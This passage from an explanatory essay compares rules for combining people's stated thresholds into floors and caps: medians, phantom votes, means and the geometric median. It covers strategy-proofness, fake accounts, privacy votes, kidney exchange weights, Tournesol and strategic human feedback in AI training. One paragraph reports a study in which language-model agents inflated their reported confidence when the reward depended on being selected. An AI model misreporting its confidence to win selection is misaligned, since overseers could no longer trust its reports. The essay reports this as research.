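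In a version called *independent markets*, one phantom stays at 0 and the others rise with equal gaps between them. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, converted to a budget of 100, three people want the splits (0, 50, 50), (50, 50, 0) and (90, 0, 10).

| Phantom votes | Food | Housing | Heating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
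| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 130 |

For food, the office ranks 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90 at the second stage and takes the middle value, 40. It stops there because the total is right.

A person can't gain by answering falsely, even though the answers affect where the phantoms stop. The proof splits the effect of a false answer into two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay where they would have stopped if the person had been honest. Each good then has an ordinary generalized median, so the false answer can only move amounts away from the person's ideal, by some total D. In the second step, the phantoms move until the budget fits again. This moves all the amounts in the same direction, by a total equal to the surplus or shortfall, which is at most D. Even if every amount moves closer to the person's ideal, the second step can at most undo the harm from the first.

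In Puppe and Rollmann's example of five people, the phantoms stop at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The result is 20, 20 and 60, so the person who had to lie under rescaling gets their ideal division by reporting honestly.

The proof assumes that people add up the differences from their ideal across all the goods and count each unit equally. Suppose one person wants 20, 50 and 30 and another wants 0, 40 and 60. Independent markets gives 20, 40 and 40. If the first person answers 30, 40 and 30 instead, that becomes the result. Both results are a total of 20 from the first person's ideal, but the lie moves ten units from heating (the third good) to food (the first). Someone who finds extra food more useful than extra heating therefore gains by lying. This is a serious limitation for floors on different necessities, since few people would consider a unit of food and a unit of heating equally important.

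Choosing a schedule for the phantoms also involves a choice of values. Independent markets keeps the proportionality of evenly spread phantoms. If six people want everything spent on food, three on housing and one on heating, it gives them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the budget. A *utilitarian* version minimizes the total distance from everyone's ideal. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) describes its phantoms as rising one after another instead of together. If 100 people want to spend everything on one good and 99 want to spend everything on another, this version gives the whole budget to the larger group's choice.

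Freeman and colleagues show that the utilitarian version is the only efficient rule of this kind, so no proportional one is efficient. Suppose two people both want 70 units for food, but one wants the other 30 for housing and the other wants them for heating. The independent markets rule gives 50 to food and 25 each to housing and heating, although both people would prefer 70, 15 and 15. An office would have trouble explaining why it set the food floor 20 units below the level both people wanted.

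The independent markets mechanism also produces the equilibrium of a voting game, for any number of goods. In the game, each person gets one credit per good and can spend any part of it, and the office divides the budget in proportion to the credits each good receives. Similarly, for a single threshold, evenly spread phantoms produce the same result as strategic averaging.

Freeman and colleagues left open whether any reasonable rule other than moving phantoms makes honesty each person's best strategy when there are three or more goods. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) reports that other such rules exist.

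### The geometric median

Another way to extend the median is to use the *geometric median*, the division with the smallest total straight-line distance from everyone's answers. The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The result is always a weighted average of the answers, so if every answer fits the budget, the result does too.

The geometric median works as if each person pulled the result towards their own answer with the same force, however far away that answer is. In Puppe and Rollmann's example of five people, it is again 20, 20 and 60. The other four people's pulls mostly cancel out there, leaving a combined force of about 0.5, which is too weak to overcome the pull of 1 from the person who gave that answer.

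People can still gain by misstating their ideals. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simple example with three voters in which honesty leaves one of them up to 15 percent further from their ideal than lying would. They also prove that no upper limit on this percentage holds for every group. They expect strong incentives to lie to be unusual in practice, because the extreme cases require the liar's ideal to be in a very precise place.

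For large groups whose answers come independently from a smooth distribution, they do find a limit. That limit is less reassuring when people disagree much more about some things than others. If the main dispute is between food and housing, for example, someone with an unusual view about heating may do better to understate it and take a stronger position in the main dispute. If many people do this, the answers contain even less information about heating, and the incentive to misreport grows.

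The proof of this limit requires at least five dimensions. A fixed budget for three goods has only two, because the third amount follows from the others. In a two-dimensional simulation, El-Mhamdi and colleagues drew 500,000 answers from bell-shaped distributions and added a bloc of 5,000 strategic voters who shared the same ideal. The bloc gained more from lying when the distribution was more stretched in one direction. An office could give less weight to differences in that direction, but no general method for finding the right weights is known.

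### Means and rescaled medians in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann's experiment with three projects compared the mean with rescaled medians. Each group played with three sets of ideal divisions. For each set, participants voted five times knowing only their own ideal and three times knowing everyone's. After each vote they saw the result but not how the others had voted.

| | Mean | Rescaled medians |
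|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Average payoff, only own ideal known | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| Average payoff, all ideals known | 34.2 | 43.4 |
| Average payoff overall | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Results with the highest possible total payoff | 0% | 13.2% |

Under the mean, people learned to exaggerate. When they had no information about the others, 21 percent of votes were honest in the first round and 2 percent in the fifth, excluding one role for which honesty was the predicted strategy. Under rescaled medians, people were somewhat more honest when they knew everyone's ideal (24 percent of votes) than when they knew only their own (16 percent), though this difference was only marginally significant.

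Participants found it harder to exaggerate when their best strategy was something other than putting everything on their favourite project. In one set of ideals, a participant who wanted 30, 15 and 55 should have given everything to the first project, because the other participants already supported the third strongly enough. Only 11 percent of votes in that set matched the predicted equilibrium, compared with 36 percent overall.

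The higher payoffs under rescaled medians are good evidence against the mean, because the researchers chose ideals for which both rules had the same predicted result. But the size of the advantage depends partly on how they paid people. A participant received

10 + 760/(4 + d)

points, where *d* was the total distance between the result and their ideal, and 100 points were worth one euro. An exact match paid 200 points, while a distance of only 6 paid 86. This favours a rule that sometimes gives one person exactly what they want. When the researchers compared total distances instead, rescaled medians were still better, but only just significantly (p = 0.049). There were only 12 independent groups for each rule.

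In two of the four sets of ideals, including the one with the lie described above, one participant could have got their exact ideal under rescaled medians by misstating it. None of the participants in that position found the misstatement that would have worked. Finding it would be even harder in an ordinary survey, where people know less about one another's views, but an organized group with good polling data could calculate it and tell its members what to write.

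## Choosing a rule for an AI system that allocates resources

An automated system applies the same floor to every case, so a small difference between two rules can add up to a lot of money. In the example where five recipients share 500 units, three of the rules have these effects.

| Rule | Floor | Units moved to poorer recipients | Units the richest recipient gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 5 | 2.6 |
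| Mean of honest answers | 36.7 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| Evenly spread phantom votes | 42.9 | 40.7 | 22.4 |

If the system handled 1,000 such groups, it would move 5,000 units under the median and 40,700 with evenly spread phantoms.

The office that runs the system should choose a rule before it reads the answers, because anyone who has already seen the seven answers can get a floor of 12, 20, 43 or 50 by picking the rule that produces it. The office knows most of the relevant facts in advance, and a small pilot survey can supply the rest.

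### Facts that should decide the rule

If the answers are estimates of a fact, such as how much a household needs for food, averaging is usually the better choice.

*Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) gives averaging some theoretical support. It covers experts who each report the median of their beliefs about a quantity between 0 and 1. Under a condition on how the experts' information overlaps, the rule that does best in the worst case is the simple average pulled towards the middle of the scale. The pull can be very strong. If seven experts all report 0, the result is 3/7. An office that trusts its experts would do better with the simple average.

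If a question mixes estimates with preferences, the office can separate the two by averaging expert estimates of what a household needs, showing everyone the result, and only then asking which floor they want.

When the office asks for preferences, people may exaggerate, depending on what they know and what they stand to gain. The Karlsruhe students, who had no money at stake, exaggerated much less than people in laboratory experiments whose pay depended on the result. The office can therefore use the mean with little risk if it asks people who have no stake in the result. If it asks people who know the rule and will be affected by the result, it needs the median, another quantile or phantom votes.

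The same caution applies if people let AI agents answer for them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents reported how confident they were in their work. Only the reward changed, while the work, the evidence and the initial confidence stayed fixed. When the reward depended only on being selected, and the system selected the most confident agents, reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, which took 95.8 percent of the eligible agents over the cutoff. A reward for accurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff. The agents were competing for selection, not voting on a shared number, but the experiment shows that an office can't assume AI agents will report honestly when exaggeration is rewarded.

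Even with the median, recipients can gain by answering falsely if their preferences have valleys, as those of three of the five recipients do. The office could ask people before they know whether they will be recipients, or ask a sample of the general public, few of whom will have such preferences.

It also matters whether the office invites a random sample or lets anyone fill in an online form. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that activists, companies and politicians want to influence algorithms that recommend content, and that we should expect them to supply false data if it works. People will probably do the same to an algorithm that distributes money. Even a strategy-proof rule doesn't stop anyone from answering twice. If someone adds two fake accounts that both answer 100, the results change as follows.

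| Rule | Seven real answers | With two fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 50 |
| Mean | 36.7 | 50.8 |
| Evenly spread phantom votes | 42.9 | 50 |

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can benefit from taking part under several accounts. They note that this property matters for votes over the internet but not for a show of hands in a meeting. None of the three rules in the table has it, so an office that collects answers through an open form has to check who is answering.

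Outsiders can't add themselves to a random sample, but chance affects the result. In the earlier case of a population split 52 to 48 between floors of 20 and 50, the median of a sample of 101 people is often 50 instead of 20. Evenly spread phantoms would give a floor of 48 for the whole population, because 48 percent support any floor between 20 and 50. With the same phantoms, a sample of 101 would give a floor between 43 and 50 about five times out of six.

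No rule can correct for an unrepresentative group of respondents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about AI systems trained on the judgments of paid contractors who don't represent the public. Pooling their answers amounts to using an aggregation rule that nobody has openly chosen, and the result doesn't reflect society's preferences.

Taking the mean or using evenly spread phantoms requires a scale with meaningful steps and ends. Floors as a percentage of the average share have natural ends at 0 and 100. Caps have a natural lower end at 100 percent, which makes everyone equal, but no obvious upper end. In the example, the scale could end at 250, where the cap stops affecting the richest recipient, or at 500, the most that one recipient could get. The choice would change where the phantoms go. If the office has no good reason to prefer one scale,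 it should use the median or another quantile.

If most answers are close together, the rules nearly agree, and the office can choose the one easiest to explain. If the answers form two camps of similar size, there is reason to put some phantoms between them. A stronger dislike of floors that are too low than of floors that are too high is a reason to use a quantile above the median.

| Fact | Rule it favours |
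|---|---|
| Answers are estimates from people with no stake in the result | Mean, lightly trimmed if typing errors are likely |
| Answers are preferences, but respondents gain nothing | Mean is acceptable |
| Respondents gain from the result and know the rule | Median, another quantile or phantom votes |
| Anyone can fill in the form | No rule is safe without identity checks |
| The scale is arbitrary | Median or another quantile |
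| Most answers are close together | Median, because it is simple |
| There are two camps of similar size | Phantom votes between the camps |
| Too low is worse than too high | Quantile above the median |

These facts can favor different choices. If people split into two camps and the scale is arbitrary, the split is a reason to use phantoms, but the scale is a reason not to space them evenly. The office could then tie the phantoms to particular floors, so that changing the scale wouldn't change the rule. For example, it could require a simple majority for any floor up to the cost of food and a two-thirds majority for anything higher.

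If the seven people have a stake in the result, the table rules out the mean. That leaves the median, which gives 20, and evenly spread phantoms, which give 42.9. Because the scale is natural and there are two camps, the case for the phantoms is stronger unless the office thinks a majority should decide, which the table can't settle.

### Voting on a privacy parameter

The proposal closest to a vote on a floor concerns privacy. Organizations that publish statistics about people can use *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the amount of noise. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the statistics less accurate, and the same value applies to everyone in the data.

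Kohli and Laskowski (2018), in *Epsilon Voting*, proposed asking each person whose data are at risk what ε they want, then using a rule to combine the answers into one value. They wanted the rule to make people answer truthfully, treat them alike and respond to their preferences. They also wanted it to be private, since asking for unusually strong protection may reveal that a person has something to hide.

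If people can have any preferences, the only rules that work are what Kohli and Laskowski call randomized dictatorships with phantoms, under which at most one person affects ε. If preferences are single-peaked, rules that generalize the median and other quantiles become possible. Single-peaked preferences are plausible here, since someone who cares about both privacy and accuracy probably has a favourite balance between them.

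The United States Census Bureau itself chose ε for the 2020 census. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), which criticizes the Bureau, reports that the Bureau started with 4.2 and published demonstration data, which users disliked. It then tried 10.61 and 19.41 before settling on 39.91 for individual demographic data. People who use the data had a chance to complain at each step. A vote would also have included people who appear in census data but never use it.

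Epsilon is also an example of an arbitrary scale. The possible loss of privacy is e^ε, which is about 67 for an ε of 4.2 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for 39.91, though the Bureau's final method gives only a relaxed version of this guarantee. If three people want ε values of 1, 2 and 10, the mean is 4.3, but averaging e^ε and converting the result back gives 8.9, while the median is 2 either way.

### Weights for kidney exchanges

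In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets tie, so the algorithm has to choose between patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, note that committees usually set the weights for such choices in an ad hoc way. They tested whether the public could set the weights instead.

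The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon's platform for paid online tasks to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it shouldn't. Age and health were the most popular. A second group of 289 people chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes combine into eight profiles, and everyone judged all 28 possible pairs.

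To combine the 8,092 choices, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile *i* a score pᵢ such that people choose *i* over *j* with probability

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Freedman and colleagues used respondents' choices to estimate how much the respondents collectively value each patient. The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, the same person with cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003. They used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of trades, because they hadn't asked anyone whether, for example, two patients with high scores should come before three with low scores.

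In simulations of five years of matching, about 61.7 percent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients with the most popular profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. The scores affected almost only patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types. Replacing the scores with nearly equal weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made very little difference, so the results depended almost entirely on the ranking.

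Using one pooled set of scores is a drawback if people disagree. The scores imply that about a third of respondents would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, but in a direct tie between the two, the algorithm always chooses the 70-year-old. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up, makes the same objection, which is similar to the objection that the median doesn't reflect how many people are on the losing side.

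Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and don't recommend using its weights. The respondents may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A real exchange would also need to consult patients, donors and surgeons, which would make the survey more legitimate but bring in people who gain from the result. The online respondents got a dollar whatever they answered, so they had little reason to lie, whereas a patient would have a strong reason to favour patients like themselves.

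### Tournesol's robust quantile

Tournesol is a platform on which volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience. Users see two videos and say which they would recommend more, and by how much. *Tournesol* (2021), an early description, stresses the importance of strategy-proof learning from these comparisons. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that has run the platform since September 2023. A later version of the paper reports more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons.

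The system turns each user's comparisons into scores, puts different users' scores on a common scale, and then combines the scores for each video. It builds on a rule from *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) called the regularized median. If user *u* gives a video the score xᵤ and has voting weight wᵤ, the result is the number *m* that minimizes

m²/(2L) + Σ wᵤ|xᵤ − m|.

The second part on its own would give a weighted median. The first part pulls the result towards 0, so a video with few votes can't get an extreme score. Suppose *L* is 0.1, Tournesol's setting, and every user has a weight of 1. If three users give a video a score of 2, the result is 0.3. It takes 20 such users to reach 2. One user with full weight can move a video's score by at most 0.1, or about 10 points on the displayed scale from −100 to 100.

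Tournesol uses a regularized version of the 20 percent quantile rather than the median, so a video scores well only if it appeals to nearly everyone. If half of the users rate a video 2 and the other half rate it −2, its 20 percent quantile is −2, which is lower than that of a video everyone rates 0.5. Hoang and colleagues chose this rule to favour videos that most people consider good over those that half the community loves and half hates.

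Before copying this choice, an office should consider what happens when people disagree. On Tournesol, a divisive video just gets fewer recommendations. In the example of seven floors, the 20 percent quantile is the second-lowest answer, 12, which leaves the poorest recipient with 15 units. A rule that requires broad agreement favours the outcome that applies when people don't agree, which for floors is usually the existing distribution.

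Tournesol's protection against fake accounts would be more useful to such an office. Users get full trust if they have an email address from an organization that doesn't hand out addresses freely, such as the World Health Organization. Trusted users can vouch for others, who then get partial trust. Accounts that nobody vouches for still count, but the system limits the total weight that accounts can get beyond what their trust justifies. The limit is 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted votes. If 20 fully trusted users have publicly judged a video, 1,000 untrusted accounts together get at most 4 votes, or 0.004 each.

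The drawback is that people without the right address or contacts have less say. This is tolerable for video recommendations, but a welfare office would give less weight to the people most likely to need the floor. The office could instead send each eligible person a single-use code.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

Developers of language models also combine many people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate a model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses that would get high ratings. Most methods assume that the ratings are honest.

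Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with three people who rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to each give it a 6. If this person answers honestly, the average is 5. If they answer 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what they want. The median is 6 in both cases, so they gain nothing by lying.

If the other two notice, they can both answer 9 and raise the average to 6. Then nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. The result is the same as under the median, but the ratings are 0, 9 and 9 instead of 3, 6 and 6, so the developer learns much less about what people think.

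*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about scores for scientific papers. It looks for a formula that predicts reviewers' overall scores from their scores on separate criteria. When all reviewers review every paper and agree on the criteria scores, minimizing the total absolute error is strategy-proof and gives each paper the median of its overall scores.

Training data usually come from comparisons rather than ratings, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how a developer combines their judgments can still influence the model, both through their answers and through the comparisons they choose to provide.

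Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how much damage one person can do. They examine methods that use each person's comparisons to estimate how much that person values various features of a response. In one example, a system chooses between two responses for two people. The first person values only the first feature, and the second person values only the second.

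| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total value for the two people | 1 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, a method that maximizes total value chooses A. But the first person can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as the other person likes it. Their stated preferences on that feature then cancel out, so only the first feature counts and the method chooses B. The first person gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5. In the worst case, one dishonest person among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

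Preventing this can also reduce total value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* people, any strategy-proof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value. The proof uses a voting theorem, under which a strategy-proof rule must either let one person decide or always choose between the same two options. The theorem does not apply to votes on a single floor if preferences are single-peaked, which is why the median can be strategy-proof without such a large loss.

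To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues make further assumptions and use a version of the median. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature, along with a range of uncertainty. It takes the median for each feature separately and then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within the uncertainty. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per person, what a person can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The loss compared with the best possible result is at most of the order of

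√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term gets smaller as more people take part, but the second gets larger. To keep the second term constant when the number of people doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons, so the developer needs eight times as many in total. These terms give an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

Two of the assumptions would often fail for floors. One is that the system can vary each feature independently, which it can't do if more money for food means less for heating. The other, which the first term depends on, is that the median and the mean get closer as more people take part. In a large population with the same mix of opinions as the seven people, the median and the mean would stay 16.7 points apart.

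*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that other researchers would pay people for honest feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more optimistic about this tradeoff. They consider systems that make many choices between two options and let people vote on each choice. A vote shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so voters can't exaggerate the strength of their preferences. One rule is to draw a person at random for each choice and pick the option that person prefers. People do best by answering honestly under this rule, because a person's answer counts only if the system draws them, and in that case it determines the choice.

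In theory, this rule can also do very badly, for example when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how often this happens using people's real choices about kidney patients, food donations, accidents with self-driving cars and chatbot responses. In all four cases, the rule lost only a limited part of the best possible total welfare. These calculations assume that people are honest and don't test whether they would be.

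Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is strategy-proof under ideal conditions, where people always choose the option they prefer and the training questions match those the system will face later. This is compatible with the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who studied methods that estimate the strength of each person's preferences and add them up. An office could similarly ask yes-or-no questions such as "Should the floor be at least 40?" Under a median or phantom rule, each answer would count for or against that floor, and nobody could make their answer count for more.

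In the same paper, floors limit how badly a system may treat anyone. The system maximizes total welfare as long as nobody's welfare falls below a set level, which amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Each increase in the level reduces total welfare by more than the last. In the chatbot data, which cover 2,387 people, most of this loss came from a small number of people who were hard to satisfy. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the level, so their method still needs the number that a vote on floors would supply.

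None of the systems and proposals described here combines people's stated thresholds to set a floor or cap in a working allocation system. Tournesol is in use, but it scores videos. The kidney study went no further than simulations, and the vote on ε is a theoretical design.

### Popular floors and just floors

A more basic objection is that no way of combining answers can make a popular floor just. If all seven people answered 10, the mean, the median and evenly spread phantoms would all give 10, even if nobody could live on it. Strategy-proofness would only ensure that people really wanted 10.

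In the kidney study, Freedman and colleagues left out race because most respondents didn't consider it an acceptable reason to put one patient ahead of another. But they selected attributes by counting how many people were for and against each one. The same procedure would have included race if enough respondents had wanted to use it, which is why protection against discrimination shouldn't depend on a survey.

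One reply is to let rights set limits on the vote, for example with a legal minimum. This works well if justice rules out very low floors but leaves room for reasonable disagreement above them. It is less useful to someone who thinks justice requires a particular floor, such as 50, because little would be left to vote on. Somebody also has to set the limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices give power to whoever makes them, but point out that existing systems already involve them implicitly. A floor that a committee picks can be as unjust as one that people vote for, and it may be harder to challenge if the committee doesn't explain its reasons.

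Another reply is to give more weight to the people whom the floor affects most. Conitzer and colleagues note that equal votes are standard in a democracy but that AI developers might have reasons to weight people differently. If the people who want 50 and 60 live on benefits and the office counts each of them twice, the median rises from 20 to 50. As long as the office fixes the weights in advance, no one with a single-peaked preference can gain by misreporting it.

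However, the people who pay for the floor are affected too. If the office counted the people who want 10 and 12 twice because they pay the most, the median would fall to 15, and the poorest recipient would get nothing extra. The office must therefore decide whose interests matter more, which is part of the question of justice it hoped to settle. Extra weight for recipients also gives more influence to people whose preferences may have valleys. Some of those affected can't answer at all. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that representatives might speak for small children, for example.

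The office could also help people think before they answer. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on selecting citizens' assemblies that represent the whole population. Even without an assembly, the office could show everyone what each floor would do. Some of the people who want 10, 12 or 15 may not realize that those floors change nothing. If the person who said 15 learned this and switched to 30, the median would rise from 20 to 30.

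More information won't always raise the floor people prefer, since they may also learn that it costs more than they thought. Even a well-informed group can prefer a floor that is too low to live on, so deliberation works better as a supplement to a legal minimum than as a replacement for one. When the office wants estimates of what a household needs, it should collect them before any discussion, so that people don't repeat one another's mistakes.
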